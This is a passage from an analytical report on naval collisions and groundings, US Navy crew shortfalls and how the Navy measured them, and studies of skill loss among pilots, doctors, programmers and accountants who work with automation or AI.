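The crew was also exhausted. The officer of the deck had been up since 04:00 the previous morning, apart from an hour's nap. The officer in charge of the combat information center had not rested before her watch. A sailor operating a night-vision camera kept falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand up. Just before the collision, the sailor pointed the camera at the Crystal and froze for about eight seconds, stunned at how close it was.

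### Empty navigation posts on the Fitzgerald

Quartermasters are the Navy's enlisted navigation specialists. Navy Times' *Lack of a senior quartermaster contributed to Fitz disaster* (2019), which also draws on Fort's report, states that the ship had lacked a chief quartermaster since early 2015. The next most senior quartermaster post had problems too, and the sailor who had qualified as assistant navigator had "poor" knowledge. In 2016 the ship's squadron warned the Navy's personnel command that the shortage of senior quartermasters was widespread among its ships and "unsustainable". The squadron was moving qualified sailors from ship to ship to cope.

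The overall shortage was smaller. The ship's fill was 93.6 percent against a target of 95, and its fit, a stricter measure, was 88.1 percent against a target of 92. The NTSB found that the ship had enough people to staff its watches under Navy rules but could not give them the eight hours of daily rest that those rules were based on. It said it was "conceivable" that this level of staffing had degraded the watch. The NTSB did not mention crew size in its findings or in the probable cause, which it gave as the bridge team's failure to act early to keep clear of the other ship.

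The lookout is the most direct link between the Fitzgerald collision and the earlier crew cuts. The Navy found that sailors were keeping a lookout only on the port side, while the three approaching ships were to starboard. USNI Blog's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see* quotes reporting by Miller and colleagues that shortages made it hard to post watches on both sides. Under optimal manning, the Navy had decided that destroyers could normally do without these lookouts.

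But the officer of the deck had known about the ships for 22 minutes, and her assistant had examined the Crystal through binoculars and urged her to slow down. A starboard lookout would have reported ships the bridge team already knew about. He might still have helped by noticing that the Crystal stayed in almost the same direction as it got closer, which is how sailors recognize a collision course by eye.

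The missing chief quartermaster may have mattered more, because a chief quartermaster trains the people who steer and navigate. More than two years without one could have weakened the whole bridge team. The Fitzgerald is therefore better evidence than the McCain that unfilled jobs reduced a crew's ability to carry out checks. It is still not strong evidence that the unfilled jobs caused the collision, since the NTSB thought a call to the captain would probably have prevented it.

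### Helge Ingstad

Norway built its frigates to sail with small crews, an approach it called lean manning. On November 8, 2018, one of them, the Helge Ingstad, was sailing to Scotland from a NATO exercise with 137 people aboard. At 04:01 it collided with the loaded tanker Sola TS outside an oil terminal near Bergen. Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the frigate ran aground and later sank.

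The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) lists seven people on the bridge: the officer of the watch, an assistant, a trainee for each, and three conscripts who took turns at the wheel and the two lookout posts.

Between 03:45 and 03:53, one officer of the watch handed over to another. They discussed a brightly lit object to starboard and wondered whether it was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. It was the tanker Sola TS, which had just left its berth and was hardly moving. Its bright deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see. The outgoing officer remembered selecting a symbol on the display and reading the tanker's name. The incoming officer took the symbol for a fixed installation.

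Both officers thought the object was stationary, so neither set the radar to track it. The bridge system gave collision warnings only about objects it was tracking. It could also select objects automatically or warn about untracked ships, but crews normally turned these functions off near the coast, where they produced alarms about the shore and moored vessels. In the 14 minutes before the collision, the system gave 12 alarms, none of them about the tanker. Someone on the bridge acknowledged one about a different ship 44 seconds before the collision.

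The helmsman had realized that the lights belonged to a ship, but he did not mention it because he assumed that the lookout had reported it and that the officers could see it on their displays. The sailor due to take over as starboard lookout was at a meal from 03:51 to 03:59 and also mistook the tanker for a quay after returning. The assistant officer was busy teaching a trainee.

A traffic center ashore at Fedje provided a second check by monitoring ships in the area. The frigate's crew had phoned it at 02:38 to announce their arrival, but the operator did not start tracking the frigate, although he normally would have. The frigate was also not broadcasting on the automatic identification system, which sends a ship's name, position, course and speed to others nearby, so his screen showed an unlabeled echo. At 03:58 the tanker's pilot asked him which ship was approaching. He did not know,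 and took well over a minute to remember the phone call. By the time the pilot called the frigate by name, the ships were about 875 meters apart.

The center's check was independent of the frigate's bridge team, but it was much less effective without the frigate's signal. The frigate kept that signal off under NATO instructions, and the Norwegian navy had arranged no substitute.

### Norway's shortage of navigators

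The investigators found that the navy had too few qualified navigators for its frigates. It had let officers take charge of a watch sooner and with less experience than before, partly because of this shortage and partly because of its career structure and its process for approving officers. Some of these inexperienced officers had to train others. The two training sessions that night also reduced the bridge team's ability to follow the traffic.

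The Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that a more experienced navigator would have been better equipped to recognize the danger. It advised the navy to reconsider how it trains and approves officers in light of its staffing concept for frigates. Every position on the bridge was filled, but staffing still contributed to the accident because of the limited experience of the people in those positions. A small crew can make this problem worse because it has few spare officers to run the ship while others teach.

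The investigators' recommendations suggest that they did not treat lean manning as the main explanation. Only two of the 15 deal with staffing, one on the frigates and one at the traffic center. Others cover deck lights, eyesight tests and the use of the identification signal. Another is to set up a system to monitor hours of rest, because the navy had not kept the records that would have shown how tired the bridge team was.

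After the collision, the crew also had trouble judging whether the ship would stay afloat. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (2021), the same body under a new name, found that they had no working stability calculator and that the chart they had instead was poorly suited to a damaged ship. They left the frigate without fully closing its doors, hatches and other openings. Closing them could have prevented it from sinking. Janes reports that investigators thought better training in damage control could have saved the ship.

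The Fitzgerald's crew did save their ship, even though most were new arrivals short on training, according to Navy Times. The ship had more than twice as many people aboard as the Helge Ingstad, which may have helped, since fighting a flood takes a lot of people. But the two ships had different damage, and the Norwegian findings concern what the Helge Ingstad's crew knew more than how many people were aboard.

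### HMNZS Manawanui

On October 5, 2024, the Manawanui was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard, ahead of a meeting of Commonwealth leaders there. At about 18:15 it was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading toward it at 6 knots, according to the shipping publication DCN. At that speed it would reach the reef in five minutes. The crew tried to turn, but the ship did not respond.

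According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Manawanui's crew left the autopilot on through a series of human errors. The ship steered with thrusters, which push in whichever direction the crew points them, and the thruster controls had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The crew concluded that the thrusters had failed.

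The standard response to a thruster failure included checking whether the ship was under manual control, but nobody did. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* reports that the ship traveled about 635 meters out of control and hit the reef several times before someone turned off the autopilot at 18:27. The captain ordered everyone to abandon ship at 18:46. All 75 people survived, and the ship sank the next day.

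As on the McCain, the equipment was working, but the crew mistook a control setting for a breakdown and left out the procedural step that would probably have revealed or corrected the mistake. The McCain's crew also had a confusing console and a history of false alarms, which could make a steering failure seem likely.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) announced 12 contributing factors in addition to the direct causes. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* quotes the court's finding that key people lacked training and qualifications, that the ship was missing instructions or procedures, and that nobody had adequately dealt with the risks of the survey. The captain did not have the required endorsement for that ship. Talanei's *Series of human errors contributed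 to Manawanui sinking* describes the 12 factors as failings of the crew, the ship and the navy as a whole.

The Manawanui's crew lacked the skill to tell an engaged autopilot from a thruster failure, and the navy had sent them close to a reef without making sure they had that skill. Another person on the bridge would have helped only if that person had thought to check the autopilot.

### Crew size in the four accidents

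The table includes the McCain, which had a crew of 280 according to the NTSB. The Fitzgerald's figure includes 22 people outside its regular crew.

| Ship | People aboard | What the crew wrongly believed | What was missing | Crew size in the official findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCain | 280 | The steering had failed | Skill with the console, clear displays, rest | Absent as a cause |
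| Fitzgerald | 315 | The Crystal would pass clear | Skill, shared information, rest | NTSB: "conceivable" effect on the watch, but not a finding. Fort: a missing chief quartermaster contributed |
| Helge Ingstad | 137 | The tanker was a stationary object | Experience, shared information | Contributory, through a shortage of qualified navigators |
| Manawanui | 75 | The thrusters had failed | Skill, training, planning | Not a direct cause; emphasis on training and qualifications |

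No official investigation named the number of people aboard as a direct cause. Where staffing did contribute, the shortage was of people with particular skills, and it mostly affected how well the others could do their jobs.

Having more people can weaken a check if each assumes someone else is making it. The Helge Ingstad's helmsman kept quiet because he thought the officers already knew about the tanker. The Fitzgerald's second-in-command did not trust one of the officers, but went to bed because he thought someone in another room would watch that officer. With fewer colleagues to rely on, either man might have spoken up, although a smaller crew would also have been more tired.

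### Ships that did not crash

These accidents cannot show how much short staffing raises the risk, because they leave out ships that were equally short-staffed and had no accident. According to ProPublica, Admiral Davidson was widely derided for defending the Navy by noting that the vast majority of its ships were not crashing. His defense was weak, since a fleet can become more dangerous while most of its ships stay safe. But anyone who blames the collisions on small crews has to account for the ships that did not crash.

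If 80 percent of ships were short of people and this had no effect on safety, all four ships in four random accidents would be short of people about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If only half of all ships were short of people, the figure would be about 6 percent, and finding shortages on all four would be much stronger evidence that they affect safety. The US Navy was closer to the first case. GAO found crew shortfalls across the surface fleet, and the Fitzgerald's squadron had reported that its other ships also lacked senior quartermasters.

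Investigators also examine a wrecked ship far more closely than one that returns safely. Fort found the taped-over button during an investigation prompted by seven deaths. Other destroyers may have had similar faults and equally tired crews that nobody recorded, which would make these problems look more distinctive of the ships that crashed than they were.

A better test would compare accident rates on ships with more and fewer qualified people, allowing for hours spent in heavy traffic. Fatal collisions are too rare for this, but near misses are more common. The Fitzgerald came dangerously close to other vessels at least three times in the weeks before it hit the Crystal, according to Miller and colleagues. The Navy found that the ship's leaders made no effort to learn why one of these incidents, in mid-May, had happened.

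## Why the Navy's own figures did not show the problem, and how slowly crews were restored

Accidents are too rare to show whether smaller crews are less safe, but the Navy also counted its sailors, inspected its ships and tracked its training. Most of these figures made ships look better prepared than they were. One set got sharply worse before the 2017 collisions, and commanders responded by granting waivers.

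### Crews measured against the budget

Until February 2021, the Navy measured crewing by comparing the number of sailors aboard its ships with the number of positions it had funded. In its 2021 audit, GAO compared the number of sailors aboard with the number of positions the ships required. The table gives enlisted averages per ship, calculated from GAO's monthly data. The averages are high because they include aircraft carriers.

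| Enlisted positions per ship | October 2016 | July 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required | 557 | 585 |
| Funded | 524 | 537 |
| Filled | 515 | 504 |
| Shortfall against funded positions | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Shortfall against required positions | 7.6% | 13.8% |

In October 2016, crews were 8 percent short of what the ships needed, but the Navy's reports showed them as almost complete. By September 2020 the real shortfall was 15 percent, about twice what the Navy's method gave. The Navy's figure was rising too, so a careful reader could have seen that the shortage was getting worse, but not how large it was.

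The 8 percent figure was too low because in 2016 the Navy was still calculating requirements with the standards it had loosened in 2002. Measured against the 2020 requirement, the crews of 2016 were about 12 percent short. Much of the apparent decline after 2016 therefore came from the Navy counting work that sailors were already doing, although new equipment and changes in the mix of ships also affected the averages.

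The Navy also used funded positions to forecast how many sailors a larger fleet would need, so a job it left unfunded one year was also missing from its plans for later years.

### Junior sailors in senior jobs

The Navy's "fit" measure is supposed to count only sailors with the right skills and pay grade. In April 2024, GAO reported that the Navy's calculation rules counted some junior sailors as filling senior positions. When GAO recalculated fit without one of these rules for jobs linked to nuclear-powered ships, fewer sailors counted as fit.

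An average can be accurate and still not show that one important person is missing. The Fitzgerald was close to its fit target even though it had been without a chief quartermaster for more than two years.

Neither fill nor fit shows whether the sailors assigned to a ship are aboard and working. In its September 2024 audit of maintenance by sailors, GAO reported staffing for one aircraft carrier, USS George H.W. Bush, on a weekday in port in October 2023. The ship required 3,197 people. The Navy had funded 2,976 positions and assigned 2,554 people, and 2,132 reported for work that morning, two-thirds of the requirement. The rest of the assigned crew might have been on leave, ill or lent to another ship.

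This was one ship on one day, and GAO did not check the reliability of the attendance data. But nobody at Navy headquarters could have supplied a better figure. Personnel officials thought Fleet Forces Command might collect attendance data, and officials there said they did not.

Shortages within a department can also be worse than the ship's average. One submarine had 18 funded positions in the division that looks after its ventilation, refrigeration and electrical power. Twelve sailors reported for duty, three of them borrowed from other ships.

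### Inspections passed with outside help

The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines the condition of each ship about every five years. Crews and shore officials told GAO in 2010 that cruisers and destroyers used to prepare for these inspections with their own sailors. After the crew cuts, the ships could no longer prepare alone, so sailors from other ships and people from shore commands helped with repairs and painting.

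Inspectors therefore saw a ship that more people had worked on than would sail on it. Helping also took sailors away from their own ships, which the inspection results did not record.

Despite the help, more ships began to fail. From 2003 to 2007, inspectors found one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat, compared with six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO seems overcautious in considering these numbers too small to establish a trend. If the seven failures had been scattered at random among the 85 inspections, six or more would have fallen in the last two years only about 0.3 percent of the time. A split chosen after seeing the data can look striking by chance, but even allowing for every possible dividing year, the probability is no more than about 2 percent.

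The timing of the failures fits the crew cuts, most of which came after 2004. Older ships or stricter inspectors could also explain the failures. The Navy later classified the inspection reports, so outsiders could not follow what happened next. Representative Rob Wittman complained about this at a January 2018 hearing, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Surface Warfare* (2019).

The Navy mostly measured training by the number of people trained, the hours each spent and the cost per person. A shorter course improves the last two figures regardless of what students learn, so replacing the six-month officers' course with discs was bound to look like a success.

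### Too few accidents to show a change

Some crew members told GAO in 2010 that the cuts could lead to more accidents. GAO counted accidents on cruisers and destroyers in the Navy's two most serious classes, which at the time meant serious injury or at least $200,000 of damage.

| Fiscal year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
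| Serious accidents | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The total is 38, or about 4.2 a year. Suppose that smaller crews raised the rate by half, to 6.3 a year. The number of years of data needed both before and after the change to detect such an increase is roughly:

years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. At these accident rates, the formula gives 7.84 × 10.5 ÷ 4.41, or between 18 and 19 years of records on each side of the change. If the Navy had cut every crew overnight in 2001, it would have needed records from about 1982 to about 2020. Even a doubling of the accident rate would take more than five years to detect.

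The formula assumes that accidents are independent and that the rate changes only once. GAO's figures are consistent with the first assumption, because they vary from year to year about as much as independent events would, but nine years is a weak test. If one faulty design caused several accidents, they would come in clusters, and the Navy would need even more data.

GAO found no definite trend in serious accidents, but there were 12 in the first four years and 26 in the next five, when crews were shrinking fastest. The yearly rate was 73 percent higher in the second period. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least 26 of the 38 accidents would fall in those five years by chance about 7 percent of the time. The increase was not statistically significant, as an official defending the cuts could fairly point out, but there were too few accidents to show that the cuts were safe.

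The accident counts also do not adjust for the number of ships or their time at sea, and rising repair costs push more accidents over a fixed dollar threshold. The Navy later raised the threshold for the most serious class from $1 million to $2 million, which makes later years harder to compare with earlier ones.

In the years just before the collisions, the accident record looked reassuring. Pendleton's testimony lists the Navy's most serious collisions and groundings since October 2008. It shows none in the 22 months from October 2014 to August 2016. The only death listed before the Fitzgerald collision was a local fisherman's in 2012.

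### Expired certifications

The Navy certifies crews in particular kinds of work, such as seamanship and air defense, and the certifications expire unless crews renew them. Lapsed certifications can give much earlier warning than accidents because every crew needs to be certified, while few crews have a serious accident.

The Fitzgerald and the McCain were both based in Japan. In January 2015, 7 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based there had expired. Pendleton reported that by June 2017, 37 percent had expired, including seamanship certifications, and more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

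Crews in Japan probably struggled to renew their certifications more because of their schedule than because of their size. The Navy's planned schedule for similar ships based in the United States set aside 26 percent of their time for training. The schedule for ships in Japan set aside none and allotted 67 percent to deployment. Navy personnel called this "train on the margins", meaning crews trained whenever they found a gap. A full crew on that schedule would also have struggled to renew its certifications, though a small crew has fewer people to spare for training.

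Commanders knew about the expired certifications and granted waivers. Representative Joe Courtney told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that Pacific Fleet was responsible for both sending ships out and deciding whether they were ready. He said this had let ships deploy without basic certifications or meaningful plans to reduce the risk. The Navy could not easily separate the two jobs because Congress had restricted how it could reorganize its commands.

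A waiver can be reasonable when a crew misses a deadline by a few weeks and a commander finds another way to manage the risk, but when a third of certifications have expired, waivers are being used in place of training. The Navy's review of its 2017 accidents proposed canceling all existing training waivers and checking the readiness of every ship based in Japan, according to The Maritime Executive.

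### How lower standards became normal

The U.S. Navy carried out two reviews after the McCain collision. The *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), produced by Admiral Davidson's command, drew on a decade of accidents. The Strategic Readiness Review, produced by an independent team, looked at how the Navy had been run across 30 years.

The Strategic Readiness Review paid particular attention to a long departure from accepted standards that had become "normalized and subsequently institutionalized", according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017). In written testimony to Congress, the U.S. Navy (2018) said the team had concluded that leaders gradually accepted more risk, relaxing safety standards to meet the demand for ships and stay within budget. Admiral Richardson said Davidson's review had similarly found that rising pressure led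 commanders to "rationalize declining standards", according to the U.S. Navy.

The rarity of accidents helps explain how this could happen without anyone deciding to run an unsafe fleet. If 80 ships have 4.2 serious accidents a year, each ship has one about every 19 years. If the rate rose by half, each ship would still have only one about every 13 years. A captain who sails with an expired certification will therefore almost certainly come home safely. Each safe return makes the waiver look more reasonable, although the ship would probably have returned safely at either accident rate.

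Some officers recognized this after the collisions. Courtney quoted one who had just returned from a deployment with few incidents and wondered, "Are we good at this or are we just lucky?"

Both reviews were written after 17 people had died, and hindsight can make separate compromises look like a steady decline. But the certification figures support the reviewers' account, because the rise began before the collisions.

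### Warnings before 2017

The Navy had repeated warnings. Its auditors objected to the new workload standards in 2005. Around 2010, the Balisle report, an internal study, found that optimal manning, the longer workweek and cuts to officer training had all made the surface fleet less prepared. In 2014, the Navy's own workweek study warned that losing sleep to fit in extra work could encourage a poor safety culture.

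GAO published its audit of crew sizes on May 18, 2017, 30 days before the Fitzgerald collision. The Defense Department agreed with all four recommendations, which included reassessing the workweek and counting work in port. By August, it had acted on none of them. Three months is a short time to change how the Navy calculates crew sizes, but the Navy had already agreed in 2010 to check the same assumptions.

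In September 2017, Pendleton told senators that the department had generally agreed with 14 recommendations on Navy readiness and had implemented one. The count is a little unfair, because seven of the 14 were at most about four months old. In the one recommendation counted as implemented, GAO had called for schedules that gave ships based overseas enough time for training. The Navy reported in 2015 that it had introduced these schedules, but two years later Pacific Fleet officials said that those for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review.

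The Navy acted faster after the collisions. It set up a committee that combined 117 recommendations from the two reviews and several other reports, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019).

### From larger requirements to larger crews

The Navy began restoring crews after 2010, and requirements rose further once it remeasured the work. Between October 2016 and July 2020, the average requirement set by its workload analysts rose 7 percent, from 547 enlisted sailors per ship to 587.

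In those years the Navy increased its funded positions by about 2.5 percent, but the average number of sailors aboard fell by about 2 percent.

GAO reported that in November 2023 the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines required 84,379 enlisted sailors and had 70,705, a shortfall of nearly 14,000, or 16 percent. The 2020 figure did not cover submarines, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of improvement.

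| Ships, November 2023 | Required | Aboard | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nimitz-class aircraft carriers | 31,720 | 25,787 | 19% |
| Ticonderoga-class cruisers | 6,120 | 3,860 | 37% |
| Wasp-class amphibious assault ships | 8,148 | 6,494 | 20% |
| All others counted | 38,391 | 34,564 | 10% |

The cruiser figure may exaggerate the danger, because the Navy was retiring that class and had put some of the ships through long modernizations, during which they needed fewer people. The shortfall on the remaining ships was 10 percent, much smaller than the overall figure but still more than the Navy's old method would have shown.

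Repairs were even harder to complete in port than at sea. GAO surveyed second-in-command officers and received answers from 91 percent of 232 ships. In the survey, 73 percent said it was at least moderately difficult to complete repairs in port with the sailors they had, compared with 63 percent at sea. This supports what crews had long told GAO about work in port.

The total backlog of maintenance done by sailors fell during fiscal year 2023, but the part serious enough to limit a ship's missions grew by about 8 percent. Crews may have been clearing small jobs while harder ones waited for parts or for people with the right skills. GAO found persistent shortages of parts, which extra sailors would not fix.

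### Budgets, recruiting and a growing fleet

By 2023, optimal manning had been over for more than a decade and the Navy had corrected many of the assumptions behind it, so at least part of the shortage of sailors must have had another cause.

Required positions can be empty because the Navy has not funded them or because it has no suitable sailor to send. In October 2016, the average ship lacked 33 sailors because their positions were unfunded and 9 because no suitable sailor was available. By July 2020, those numbers had risen to 48 and 32. Lack of funding still accounted for more of the gap, but the shortage of available sailors had grown much faster. On the George H.W. Bush in 2023, more positions were funded but empty (422) than unfunded (221).

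Recruiting trouble, including a missed enlisted recruiting target in 2023, made this worse, but it cannot explain why the gap had already reached 15 percent in 2020. A larger fleet cannot explain all of the gap either, although it would have added to the strain. In 2017 the Navy planned to grow from 287 ships to 308 by 2021 with almost exactly the same number of active-duty personnel, which would have left about 7 percent fewer people per ship.

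The old cuts may still leave the Navy short of experienced sailors. Someone the Navy did not recruit in 2005 would have had 18 years of experience in 2023 and might have been a chief petty officer training others. GAO's figures do not show how many such people are missing.

### Correcting the figures

The Navy began tracking required positions in February 2021, but it has been slower to change how it counts the people in them. GAO made 11 recommendations about crew data in April 2024. By May 2026 the Navy had fully carried out one, documenting how it decides whether to change its crewing targets. GAO was still waiting for proof that the Navy had stopped counting junior sailors in senior jobs when it reports to Congress.

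The Navy rejected three of the recommendations. One was to state clearly that only its workload analysts can validate a ship's requirements. GAO had found that the Navy's main personnel database sometimes listed higher or lower requirements than the analysts had approved, so even a comparison with required positions can use the wrong number.

GAO also lists all seven recommendations from its September 2024 maintenance audit as open. One is for the Navy to collect and report data on how many of a ship's assigned sailors are available for duty.

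## Skill loss among experts who work alongside automation

A sailor who is aboard and available for duty can do little to check automated equipment if he can no longer do the job without it. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill among airline pilots and doctors who use automation every day, and at an accounting firm that gave up its automation. They have also tested whether programmers who learn with AI acquire the skill at all.

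### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In a simulator, the researchers took away different parts of the automation and scored how well the pilots kept to their assigned course, altitude and speed.

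The pilots had mostly kept their control skills, although Bainbridge had expected operators to lose fine control through disuse. Only two of the 16 ever practiced flying with the autopilot turned off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. Yet when the pilots flew the approach to the runway by hand, they held every assigned altitude. They had more trouble when they had to break off the landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

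The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, and lost track of where they were and what came next. The researchers took away the computer that follows the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. They remembered how the equipment worked, and all but one could still tune a beacon. But seven misjudged the point where they should break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterward, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

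The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three kinds of instrument fail.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

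Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not look at the working instrument across the cockpit. Half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before resolving the airspeed problem. The copilot worked for the researchers and had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions, so a normal two-person crew might have done better.

The study's main weakness is that Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group, so the pilots may never have been much better at these tasks. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots lose navigation skill when they stop following what the automation is doing, but people whose minds wander may navigate badly however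 much they practice. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

A larger study, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice was a better predictor of the pilots' performance than total experience or time since flight school. This suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice. However, the researchers did not assign the pilots different amounts of practice, so the result may partly reflect that pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

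In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA also had little ability to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

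Even if airlines counted manual flying accurately, the total could rise while pilots' weakest skills continued to fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said they sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The computer then still works out what the aircraft should do, and the pilot carries out its instructions. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep pilots sharp at reading their instruments, and it gives pilots no practice in navigating.

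### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the clinics began using AI to highlight possible growths on some days but not others.

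The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so the doctors may have missed more adenomas or there may have been fewer to find. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening program, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose by about three-quarters. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate,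 but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred, and they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was deskilling doctors.

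The fall was also larger among the five women, whose rate went from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, than among the men, whose rate went from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent. By simple arithmetic, the women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Doctors who start with an unusually high rate tend to fall back toward the average, which could explain why some fell further than others. It would explain the overall fall only if the whole group had been unusually successful before the AI was introduced.

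Loss of skill through disuse is not a convincing explanation, because the doctors were still getting plenty of practice, with only 18 percent fewer unaided examinations than before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to rule out a gradual decline from other causes, but it is equally a reason to doubt rapid deskilling.

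When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. An earlier trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate to about 34 percent. Detection fell both with and without AI, which could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the doctors had instead become worse, then within three months the AI had left the clinics finding fewer adenomas even with its help. Budzyń and colleagues accept something close to the second explanation, suggesting that trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

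The researchers' explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. If they are right, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not searching as hard.

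The study is therefore good evidence that unaided detection fell at these clinics, but weak evidence that doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI. Researchers could also show doctors the same recordings before and after months of using AI, which would rule out a change in patients as the explanation.

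### Programmers learning with AI

Experts also have to keep learning, because the systems they check keep changing. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

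Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who did not. The paper describes this as 17 percent, though it is closer to 15 percent of the total. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, gives average scores of about 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what an AI has written. This is likely because programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them. They typically ran into three, while those with AI ran into one.

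The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 participants without AI did not. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
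| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The programmers who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand spent longer with it but scored about the same as those who pasted it. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. Better programmers may ask better questions, so the table does not show that a manager could raise the low scores by telling people to ask for explanations.

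The experiment covered about an hour of learning and the quiz came straight afterward, so it does not show what people would remember a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o, a chat model much weaker than current AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this. Their result concerns failure to acquire a skill, which could happen to experts learning a new system even if they kept all their old skills.

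Other trials also suggest that what the AI does matters more than whether people have it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with about a thousand high school students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practiced empathic conversation themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

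### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm that withdrew its staff's software and only then discovered what they had forgotten. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm.

The software handled fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. The firm's accountants had to track this loss separately for their clients' accounts and for tax. From 2008 the software did this for them and produced finished tax reports. It worked so well that queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but began to submit them without checking. They could view explanations of the software's calculations but rarely did. One accountant said,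 "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself."

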